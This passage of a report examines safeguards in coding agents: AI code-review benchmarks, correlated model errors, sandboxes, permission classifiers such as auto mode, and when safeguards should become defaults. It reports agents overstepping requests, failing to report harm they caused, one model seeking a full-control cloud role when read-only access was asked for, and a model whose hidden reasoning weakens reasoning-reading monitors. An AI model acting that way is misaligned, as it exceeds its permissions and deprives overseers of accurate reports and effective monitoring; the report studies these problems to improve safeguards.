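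Other benchmarks give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best systems detected about a third of known defects. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review agents identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Older models explain part of the gap, since the strongest one in *CR-Bench-v2* was GPT-5.2. The AI reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* also worked mainly from the diff, whereas the ones Yang and colleagues tested could search the whole project and run its code.

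Even so, the AI reviewers in Yang's study spent only 8% of their turns running code. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most failures occurred because they misjudged code they had opened. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. The reviewers also did considerably worse on private code from one large company, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

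A reviewer that comments on everything would score well on these measures, so false alarms matter too. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, but Shen and colleagues did, using 55 faulty and 35 correct patches to Django, a popular web framework. All 90 patches had passed the original tests, so the faulty ones had errors that were harder to catch.

| Reviewer and effort setting | Faulty patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
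|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Suppose 100 patches have passed their tests and 17 are faulty, which is about the share of Django patches that the stronger tests reject. Opus on high effort would reject about nine of the faulty patches and five of the correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 91% would be correct, up from 83% before its review, but about a third of its rejections would be mistakes. The improvement is worth twelve cents if somebody checks the rejections.

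The reviewers may be somewhat better than the table suggests, because some of the "faulty" patches failed tests that were probably too strict. Without those patches, Opus no longer did clearly better at high effort than at low. Shen and Zhang work on Trust My Bot, a harness in which an AI reviewer checks every change before it enters the shared code, yet they conclude that no setting reliably blocks faulty changes.

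False-alarm rates also depend on the code. In *Pramana* (2026), the false-alarm rates of the same reviewers, given the same prompt, differed by about 40 percentage points between two sets of supposedly correct programs. Some of the "false alarms" turned out to be real defects that the tests had missed.

A team that judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem useful can overestimate how many defects it catches. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Many of its comments were reasonable suggestions unrelated to those defects.

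### How common is AI review?

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe in 2026. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 12% of developers said they rely on another AI tool when they review agent code.

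The two questions are very different. Like Sonar, LeadDev asked about organisations, while Wu and colleagues asked developers about their own reviews. The phrase "another AI tool" also excludes an agent that checks its own work, which LeadDev's respondents could well have counted. The sponsor and the choice of respondents may also have raised LeadDev's figure, but the difference in wording alone could account for much of the gap.

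AI review doesn't seem to have replaced human review in these organisations. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. Checking the flags removes false alarms but can't reveal defects the reviewer missed. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so most probably don't know how much their reviewers miss.

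### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of defects, and a defect escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of defects escape. But some defects are hard for everyone, and two copies of a model may share a blind spot. If each reviewer misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that escapes both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

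With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28.

| Correlation | Defects that escape both, out of 100 | Extra defects the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer therefore catches half as many additional defects as it would if the misses were independent. It misses 70% of the defects that got past the first reviewer, although it misses only 40% of defects overall. It also adds false alarms: if each reviewer wrongly rejects 6% of correct changes, the two together reject between 6% and 12%.

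Yang and colleagues tried several ways to improve the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found fewer bugs than Claude Opus 5 on average across the two halves of their benchmark.

| Set-up | Bugs found in the first five comments | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 57% | $1.80 |
| One reviewer, told to be comprehensive | 63% | $1.60 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 60% | $3.60 |
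| Three copies of the model | 61% | $6.30 |
| Three different models | 60% | $6.20 |
| Five copies of the model | 62% | $9.80 |

Improving the instruction helped more than adding four reviewers, and it cost far less. Groups of different models did no better than copies of one model. The five-comment limit held the larger groups back a little, but it also reflects how much a busy developer will read. The better instruction made little difference for Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

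*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a similar result with older models. Pooling two models' findings lowered a score that combines bugs found and false alarms, because the second model mostly found the same bugs as the first and added its own false alarms. In 19 of 150 code samples, none of the five models found anything.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

More direct measurements come from programs that models wrote independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-interception program. In the original experiment, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The 2026 study used 48 programs written by AI agents and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared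 with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Still, when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and a majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. So using different models helps when they write the code, even though it made little difference when they reviewed it in Yang and colleagues' study.

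Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, especially if they are accurate or come from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

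These figures show that independence is a bad assumption, and that stronger models don't remove the problem. But they don't give the correlation needed for the two-reviewer formula, because voting is a harsher test than review. One correct model can't outvote several wrong ones, while a single reviewer is enough to flag an error.

Reviewers with different information or abilities may miss fewer of the same bugs. Half of the bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues came from comments that human reviewers made before a change was merged. The other half, which the reviewers had missed, came from later bug fixes. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs they missed, so together they would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. This works out to a correlation of only about 0.17 between human and AI misses. The true correlation is probably higher, since the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody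 has found. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the agents at spotting severe bugs.

That total is also accurate only if people read just as carefully when an AI has already commented. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of severe issues they found or save them time.

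### What happens to agents' pull requests?

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues of 157 open-source projects on GitHub. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of those written by people. The shares merged without revision were closer, at 54.9% and 58.5%.

Siddiq and colleagues looked at more than 33,000 pull requests by five agents and identified 1,293 that concerned security. Maintainers took longer to review these than the agents' other pull requests and merged a smaller share of them, which suggests that they check more carefully where a mistake could do more damage. But rejection was more closely linked to complexity and wordiness than to security topics. Maintainers may be rejecting changes they can't easily check, as well as ones with visible faults.

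Review takes more time as agents produce more code. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Longer reviews could mean more care, larger changes or code that is harder to follow.

Merge rates are also a poor measure of whether review works. Agents and people may submit different kinds of changes, and a maintainer who merges a pull request may have read every line or only seen that the tests passed. To find out how many bugs got through, researchers would have to count the ones that people later traced to the merged code.

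## Which safeguards do the tools now include, and which are on by default?

Coding agents now include most of the safeguards common in users' workflows, but many are off by default. Anthropic's Claude Code starts with a second model that reviews risky actions but no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex starts with a sandbox but leaves its reviewing model off.

The table compares Claude Code and Codex with Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal. The Claude Code entries follow Anthropic's documentation from September and October 2026, including *Choose a permission mode*. The Codex entries combine OpenAI's documentation with the July 2026 source code that Barbaste and colleagues examined, and the Gemini CLI entries rely on their study alone. "Included" means that the code has the feature, whether or not it is on by default.

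| Safeguard | Claude Code (September–October 2026) | Codex (2026) | Gemini CLI (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before editing | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Test before reporting completion | Instruction by default; enforcement optional, with a hook | Enforcement optional, with a hook | Enforcement optional, with a hook |
| Sandbox | Optional | On by default | Included |
| Approval of risky steps | On by default; a classifier decides | On by default; the user decides | On by default; the user decides |
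| Checkpoint | On by default | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI review | Of actions: on by default. Of code: optional | Of actions: optional | Of actions: absent |
| Action log | Session record | Session record | Session record |

A tool's absence from a list of tools with a feature is weak evidence that it lacks that feature. Barbaste and colleagues name four harnesses with checkpoints and don't list Codex or Gemini CLI. But they also leave out Claude Code, which has automatic checkpoints.

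The Google column is also the most likely to be out of date. Google ended Gemini CLI for its consumer plans on 18 June 2026 and is moving users to Antigravity CLI, which is closed source. The column describes Gemini CLI, which companies can still use but most individual users have had to leave.

### What the defaults leave out

Safeguards that are "on by default" can protect different things in different tools. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts and keeps the 100 most recent ones. Anthropic says these cover only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so going back to a checkpoint won't restore a file that the agent changed or deleted with a shell command. Checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents. In the billing example, the user could undo a bad edit to billing.py, but not a shell command that emptied a folder of old invoices. Anthropic also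 says that developers who build their own agents on Claude Code's software kit have to turn checkpoints on themselves.

Claude Code's sandbox also has gaps. According to Anthropic, it limits shell commands and the programs they start, while the agent's file-editing tools, the user's hooks and some other processes run outside it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without one. Users can change the last two behaviours, but someone who doesn't know about them and never tests the sandbox could wrongly believe it is protecting them.

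Codex limits access to files and the network by default. In the cloud version, OpenAI runs each task in a separate container. Passwords and keys that the user has stored as secrets are available during setup, but Codex removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't misuse them. This wouldn't protect a key that someone had left in an ordinary project file, as happened at PocketOS.

All three tools keep a record of each session, so the table lists them as having a log. The records are mainly meant to let users resume a conversation. To find out what an agent did on an earlier day, a user has to find the right record and read through it. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that few developers do this.

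### What eleven harnesses do about permissions

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, pinned to July 2026 releases where available. Four come from companies that make models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral), and seven are open-source projects. They described seven parts of each harness, including the loop, the tools, the memory and the safety controls. They didn't run the systems, so the study shows which controls exist but not how well they work.

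Some of its details may be outdated or wrong. The researchers studied an unofficial copy of Claude Code's code that had circulated since March 2026, and the product had changed by July. They used Claude for much of the source analysis and drafting, and report that they checked the findings against the code. They also corrected their first edition, from April, which had misidentified the language of Codex's permission rules. Their description of how a harness is built should stay accurate longer than their lists of features.

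The eleven systems handle permissions very differently. Codex has the most elaborate arrangement, with four layers:

1. Rules allow a command, forbid it or require approval, depending on how it begins.
2. The user's hooks can block an action.
3. If the user has turned it on, a reviewing model judges requests that would otherwise need the user's approval. It refuses if it runs out of time or returns an unreadable answer.
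4. The operating system enforces the sandbox.

A Codex rule can also contain examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file. This test catches some of the silent failures described earlier, such as a hook that stops protecting old migrations because of a mistake in its script, but it can't catch mistakes that the examples don't cover.

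By contrast, OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, allows nearly everything inside the project by default. It asks the user before touching folders outside the project, reading files that usually hold passwords, or making the same tool call three times in a row. Pi, a deliberately small harness, runs its built-in tools without asking. Its documentation argues that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

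Claude Code's sandbox shows that the worry behind Pi's lack of a built-in sandbox is reasonable. But the rebuilt incidents suggest that even a partial limit can prevent a lot of damage, and Pi users who want isolation have to add it themselves. The worry about sandboxes is a better reason to state exactly what a sandbox covers than to leave it out.

A few controls apply even when the user has switched approvals off. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, always blocks twelve kinds of command, such as wiping a disk or shutting down the machine. It reads the approval-skipping setting only at startup, so that hostile text can't change it later. Claude Code won't automatically approve the removal of a critical folder, such as the home directory, even in the mode that skips permission checks.

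Building a sandbox for all three major operating systems takes a lot of work, but developers of large systems seem to choose whether to do it. In April, the two largest systems in the study were the only two that had one. The July edition added Hermes and OpenCode, which are about as large and have no such sandbox of their own.

The study also found that OpenCode doesn't enforce one of its warnings. According to the description of the editing tool that the model is given, an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but the researchers found no code that tracks which files the model has read. The warning may still make the model more careful.

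### Checking the work before the agent can stop

Users often ask agents to verify their work before declaring it finished. It was the most common specific rule in Zarzycki's count of rule files. Yet of the eleven harnesses, only Hermes has what Barbaste and colleagues call a verify-on-stop guard, which works like this:

1. The model returns a message without a tool request, which would normally end the turn.
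2. The harness looks at whether the agent changed any code files during the turn.
3. If it did, the harness looks for fresh evidence that the agent verified the result.
4. If there is no such evidence, the harness withholds the final answer and makes the model continue.
5. If there is evidence, or the agent changed no code, the turn ends.

The guard acts only when the agent tries to stop, so it adds much less work than a check after every step, but it can also miss a lot. In the billing example, the agent ran its new function once, with a single date, before reporting that the error was gone. A guard that accepted this run as evidence would have let the agent stop. Hermes can confirm that some check took place, but someone still has to supply the right dates.

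Two other harnesses do something similar. Aider, an open-source coding agent, checks the model's edits for syntax errors and failed tests and sends any problems back to the model, up to three times by default. OpenHands, also open source, offers a mode in which a second model judges the finished run and either accepts it or has the agent continue. The second model can consider what the user wanted, which a syntax check can't, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

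Users of Claude Code and Codex can build their own version with a hook. Destefanis explains that Claude Code has a "Stop" event, which occurs when the model finishes responding, and Codex has an event with the same name. A user can attach the project's tests to it, as in the billing example. This is stricter than the guard in Hermes because the user chooses which tests must pass, but the user has to know that hooks exist and have tests to run. Hooks were rare in the public projects that Galster and colleagues examined.

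Vendors also encourage verification by default, through built-in instructions and training. Claude Code's instructions include running the tests, and OpenAI has trained a coding model to run them until they pass. But hardly any of these harnesses enforce verification unless the user sets that up, so what users get differs from what they ask for mostly in reliability.

### How auto mode became a default

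Anthropic has documented how one safeguard went from optional to default. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before most actions. According to Anthropic, users who were tired of the prompts could either use the sandbox or start the program with an option that skipped every permission check.

Anthropic first offered the sandbox as a trial feature. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* tells users to start it with a special command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* later introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers, with other business customers to follow. Users had to enable auto mode themselves, and it was off by default in the desktop app.

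In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. Users who had chosen a mode themselves kept it, although they might be asked once whether to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on those plans for the classifier's extra work. In late September the documentation still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise customers and people who pay by usage. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

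In its announcement, Anthropic cited users' behaviour as a reason for the change, including that they approved 97% of prompts and started a quarter of sessions with checks switched off. Many of these users had been removing a safeguard that got in their way rather than building their own, and Anthropic replaced it with one they were more likely to keep. The engineer at Nuro who had built a hook with a reviewing model came closer to inventing auto mode, but nothing published shows that Anthropic got the idea from that hook.

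The sandbox addressed the same complaint and is still optional. Anthropic describes it as safe but demanding, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Auto mode needs no setup. That and the commercial appeal of agents that work for hours without stopping probably explain much of the difference. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but early adopters may have been more productive anyway, so the mode's own effect may be smaller.

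The classifier now blocks more actions than it did in the preview. These include deploying to a live system, discarding uncommitted changes, and deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved and from approving its own pull requests. These restrictions resemble rules that users and companies had written for themselves, and some would apply to the incidents described earlier. The documentation gives version numbers for many of the additions but not the events that led to them, so crediting any one incident would be a mistake.

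### OpenAI's different route

OpenAI's *Auto-review* also uses a reviewing model, but only for requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for example to reach a website. A separate agent can decide, instead of the user, whether to allow these requests. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, reviews most actions. If OpenAI's reviewer makes a mistake about one request, the sandbox still limits everything else the agent does.

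OpenAI's reason for the feature is that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to contact an ordinary website. OpenAI uses the feature for its own work with Codex, but it is off by default for customers. Unless they turn it on, permission requests go to the user.

The two companies have built much the same safeguards but turn on different ones by default. With default settings, Codex protects more firmly against access outside the project but interrupts the user more when a task needs the network. Claude Code interrupts less and can check whether an action fits the request, but it relies on a model that sometimes gets this wrong. Users can turn on both kinds of protection in either product.

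### Ninety days of copying

Barbaste and colleagues had examined eight of the eleven harnesses in April 2026, so they could compare the same systems' code three months apart. The clearest change is that vendors had copied one another. Codex now has hooks, and almost all of their event names match Claude Code's. It also has a tool for importing Claude Code's saved sessions and settings. OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format. In code comments, Hermes's developers credit Codex for the idea of a reviewing model and OpenCode for part of the editing tool.

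This is much better evidence of influence than the order in which features appeared. Two teams might both think of running a script before a command, but they are unlikely to choose the same long list of names by chance. Without such traces, even the researchers are unsure where a feature came from. For example, OpenHands divides the prompt so that the unchanging part is cheaper to reuse. The researchers describe this as an independent discovery in one passage and as adopted from Claude Code in another.

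They also report that features spread quickly. Planning modes went from two of the model makers' own four harnesses to all four, and reviewing models from one harness to two. Some of their other figures are less convincing. Checkpoints, for example, rose from one harness to three, but the additional harnesses all joined the study in July, so the increase may only show that they looked at more systems.

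This copying makes agreement between vendors weaker evidence of what users need, just as it does with users' rule files. Four companies may offer a planning mode because they all found that users need it, or because some matched a competitor. Copying should also make it easier for users to move a hook written for Claude Code to Codex.

The study also describes policy moving from prompt text to configuration. In April, every system prompt in the study that mentioned Git barred the agent from committing changes on its own. By July, Mistral had dropped this ban from its agent's prompt, which now explains how to commit. Codex's newest prompts don't mention commits at all. None of the eleven prompts lets an agent push its commits to a shared server or rewrite a project's history on its own.

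The harnesses now offer more configuration. Nine of the eleven have hooks, and a company that uses Codex can set limits that its employees and projects can't loosen. But the commit rule is a poor example of a rule moving from the prompts to the settings. Mistral's new policy is still prompt text. Codex had a setting for commits for a while, but by July nothing used it, so the rule seems to have disappeared. Overall, there is little sign that the controls added to the settings are the same rules that were removed from the prompts.

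### How much can the model do itself?

A developer may also remove a rule from the prompt because the model no longer needs it. Barbaste and colleagues favour this explanation for Codex. The prompt for GPT-5.2 included an instruction not to fix unrelated bugs, which is missing from the prompt for the GPT-5.6 models. But they only read the prompts, and didn't test whether the newer models stay within a request without the instruction. OpenAI may instead have removed it because it had little effect, or because it made the model too cautious.

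Six of the harnesses tell the model in similar words not to do more than the user asked. Claude Code's prompt, for example, warns against adding features or tidying up code beyond the request. Another instruction, in the March copy of the code, forbids the model to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures. Anthropic introduced this instruction for its own staff first. Companies wouldn't include these rules if they thought their models already followed them perfectly.

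In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code sometimes went beyond the request, but not when the user had stated the limits. This suggests that the model can stay within a stated limit but doesn't always infer one. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents often failed to report the harm they had done. Overstepping and misreporting can occur separately, so a single score for good behaviour wouldn't show which one a user should guard against.

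Anthropic has tried to measure overstepping in real use. It had a model score sessions that its safety systems had flagged, rating each from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 is a change that the user can easily undo and 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database. The second score distinguishes an agent that deletes data on request from one that does so on its own initiative.

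However, the scores describe the model and the harness together. Anthropic used them to compare manual approval with auto mode, and a session in which the classifier blocked a harmful action would look harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier stopped it, but in a harness without one, Claude might have gained far more access than the task required.

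Controls that limit what a model can access offer less protection against a false report, because a user who reads that the work is finished may see no reason to check it.

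## When should a common safeguard become a default, and where should it be built?

A common safeguard should become a default when it saves users more trouble than it causes, including users who would never have set it up themselves. The best candidates are checks that run without anyone's attention and limits that prevent irreversible harm. Popularity alone is a weak reason to make a safeguard the default, partly because so many users got theirs from the same sources.

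### Users who build before the makers do

The best-known argument for learning from users comes from the management scholar Eric von Hippel. *Lead Users* (von Hippel, 1986) starts from a problem in market research. In a fast-changing field, most customers can't say what they will need because they haven't experienced it yet.

Some customers do have that experience. *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) defines lead users as those who have a need months or years before most of the market does and would benefit a lot from a solution. That benefit explains why they often build something themselves instead of waiting.

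Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tested the idea on software for designing circuit boards. Of the 136 users who completed the first questionnaire, 23% worked at firms that had built their own design system. Experts from five of the most advanced firms then specified the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them already had working. Urban and von Hippel described this system and two others to a wider group of users, who compared them with their current systems. Of the 71 who gave usable answers, 78.6% ranked the experts' system first and 4.9% ranked the best commercial system first. The group preferred the experts' system even at twice the price.

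Another option was a system that a lead user had built for boards curved to fit odd spaces, but only 6.5% ranked it first. The contract rule in the billing example is similar because it solves a real problem for one firm but is useless to others.

Developers who ran agents for hours at a time in 2025 closely resemble lead users. An engineer at Nuro who wrote a hook to review an agent's actions had a working version before Anthropic released auto mode. But the firms in the circuit-board study had spent heavily on their own systems, while a line in a rule file takes seconds to write and may have come from a model's draft. According to von Hippel, people build their own solutions when they expect a large benefit, so a hook that someone has maintained for a year is better evidence of a need than a thousand copied lines. Makers should also repeat the last step of the circuit-board study by finding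 out whether ordinary users want the result.

### What a default changes

If makers left a safeguard off by default, many people would never turn it on. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 such comparisons. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot across the 58 comparisons. It was clearly positive in 46, unclear in ten and negative in two.

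Asking users to choose can sometimes work nearly as well as setting a default. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ donation study in which 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. A maker that isn't sure whether to turn on a sandbox by default could therefore make users choose once, during setup. In the paper's own experiments, defaults mattered most when people decided quickly and had little or no effect when they took longer.

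None of this research is about coding agents, and developers do change some defaults. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 27% usually kept the tool's default model. But the choice of model affects every task, so developers have a reason to think about it. They have much less reason to open the settings for a safeguard that matters once in a thousand sessions. Some developers can't change the settings anyway. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think their own team could choose the model.

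Defaults also work partly as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when people took the default as a recommendation. If an AI reviewer is off by default, some users will conclude that they don't need one.

### Developers differ more than their tasks do

One objection to any default is that users want different things. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Of the developers who rated testing, 53% gave it a 4 or 5, compared with 34% of those who rated planning. But 12% supervised testing closely, and 13% let the agent plan independently.

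The researchers then estimated that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Knowing who gave a rating therefore helps predict it much more than knowing which activity it was for. Some of the unexplained 70.3% is probably noise, and some may come from developers who trust agents with different things, such as one who delegates tests but not documentation and another who does the reverse.

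A single level of autonomy for everyone would suit few of these people. But the ratings measure what developers allow, which may have little to do with the risk. An agent can delete a database whether the developer is trusting or cautious. The tools may also contribute to the pattern. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it awkward to be strict about security and relaxed about documentation.

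So these differences justify letting people adjust how often an agent checks in with them, but not leaving out protection against serious damage. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions rather than leave them to each person's habits.

### What would earn an agent more autonomy

The same survey asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy and what one thing they would fix or add. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, and an answer could be in more than one.

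| What developers asked for | To give more autonomy (175 answers) | One thing to fix or add (97 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable: gets the work right and checks it | 66% | 60% |
| Observable: shows what it does and why | 35% | 13% |
| Bounded: keeps within permissions and limits | 34% | 11% |
| Reversible: mistakes can be limited or undone | 19% | 8% |

Of the answers about autonomy, 59% mentioned at least one of the last three. One respondent would be happy to let agents do much more on their own if it were hard for them to cause "a large, silent failure".

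How often people mentioned limits depended on the question. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for one improvement. Some of that gap arises because the second question allowed only one answer. Still, a company that asks its customers what to fix will hear mostly about mistakes in the work, and may conclude that few of them care about limits.

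Wu and colleagues turn their findings into four proposals for the makers of agents:

- Confirm the goal and scope before starting, instead of only asking about single actions along the way.
- Match permissions to risk, so that harmless actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed.
- Show which files or systems an action will change, and keep a record that is as easy to review as a diff.
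- Provide checkpoints and rollback for other actions as well as for code.

They haven't tested any of these. Other work gives some support to the second and fourth. Limits on tools prevented most of the harm in the rebuilt incidents, and agents using the experimental filesystem YoloFS undid most of the hidden damage they had caused. The first and third depend more on whether people read what the agent shows them. Users reject many of Claude Code's plans, which is mildly encouraging for the first.

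### Warnings, better models and unnoticed failures

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, so each default that adds an approval prompt makes the other prompts less effective. Most of the common safeguards, such as checkpoints, sandboxes and test runs, don't need a prompt and require no attention until something goes wrong. Makers can add several of these while removing prompts, which should make people more likely to read the prompts that remain.

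Better models may also make a check unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already avoids the mistake that destroyed the iCloud documents, and a check that users needed in 2025 could waste their time two years later. Makers should retest each check when they release a new model and drop those that no longer find many mistakes.

But improving the model can make people and tools worse at catching its mistakes. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. Automatic monitors can have a similar problem. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that relies on reading this reasoning will miss more. Safeguards that limit access or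 restore files don't have this weakness.

Users don't build safeguards against failures they don't notice, and this is the objection I find hardest to answer. A researcher whose code silently drops patients from a table has no reason to add a check for it. The developer with the $2,400 cloud bill went six months without knowing anything was wrong. Lead users have the same problem even though they are ahead of the market. Von Hippel acknowledges that their insights are as limited by their own experience as anyone else's.

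A list of homemade safeguards will contain too many remedies for quick, visible failures and too few for slow ones. Makers can correct for this by planting errors and counting how many get through, auditing finished work months later, or studying incidents that nobody noticed at the time. They can treat a homemade safeguard as good evidence that a problem exists, but they can infer very little from the absence of one.

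### When does a check pay for itself?

Checks also take time and money, but arithmetic can settle this objection if the numbers are known. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes per task, errors occur in 5% of tasks, and the check catches 60% of them. If an error that gets through takes 90 minutes more to deal with than one caught now, the check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 90 = 2.7 minutes per task, more than the 2 minutes it takes. If the difference is only 20 minutes, the check saves 0.6 minutes and isn't worth doing. The check breaks even when the difference is about 67 minutes.

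False alarms make this worse. Suppose the check also objects to 6% of correct results, and each objection takes ten minutes to dismiss. That adds 0.95 × 0.06 × 10 = 0.57 minutes per task. In general, the time saved per task is

pqL − c − (1 − p)fa

where p is the share of tasks with an error, q the share of errors the check catches, L the extra cost of an error that gets through, c the cost of the check, f the share of correct results it objects to and a the cost of dismissing an objection.

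| Cost of an error that gets through | Saved by catching errors | Net, without false alarms | Net, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| 90 minutes | 2.7 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| 8 hours | 14.4 | +12.4 | +11.8 |

These numbers are invented, but the formula helps answer the earlier objections. Even without false alarms, the check saves time overall only if the error rate is above 3.7%. If a better model made errors in 2.5% of tasks, the check would save 1.35 minutes per task at 90 minutes per error, which is less than the check itself takes. A maker that measures error rates can therefore work out when to remove a check.

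The formula also shows why it is easy to have too many checks. After the first check, errors remain in only 2% of tasks. If each error wastes 90 minutes, a second check that takes as long as the first and catches 60% of the remaining errors saves an average of 1.1 minutes per task, which is less time than the check takes. If its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first check, as in the earlier example with two reviewers, it catches only 30% of the remaining errors. It would then save time overall only if each error wasted more than five and a half hours.

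A default also has to work for a mixed group of users. Suppose half the users lose 90 minutes to an error and the other half lose 20. Without false alarms, turning the check on for everyone loses an average of 0.35 minutes per task, while turning it on only for the first half saves an average of 0.35. So the best default often depends on the situation. A harness can't determine how much time an error would waste, but it can often detect whether a change is going into shared code or into a folder created that morning.

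This arithmetic counts only the user's own time, so it leaves out harm to others, such as customers who get a wrong invoice or a maintainer who has to review a careless pull request. That harm can justify a default that some users would rather turn off. An average also hides how bad the worst case is. A small firm would hardly notice losing 76 seconds in each of 1,900 sessions, which adds up to a week's work, but losing the only copy of its customer records could put it out of business.

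### Settling what the task is: mostly the model

Many developers want an agent to stop when its instructions are ambiguous. If answering a question takes the user a minute, including the interruption, and a wrong guess loses them 30 minutes, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above about 3%. The chance is far higher than that for the choice between 28 February and 1 March in the billing example, but usually far lower for the choice of a variable name.

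Telling these cases apart requires understanding the request, so it is mainly a job for the model. A harness could require a question before every task, but most questions would be pointless and people would soon stop reading them. Users can help by writing local facts in a rule file, but they can't list every one in advance.

The model is hard to rely on because trained habits don't always carry over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its makers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic also warns in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, that the model may not always behave that way. A model that has learned to ask about ambiguous dates could still guess when it is unclear which customers to bill.

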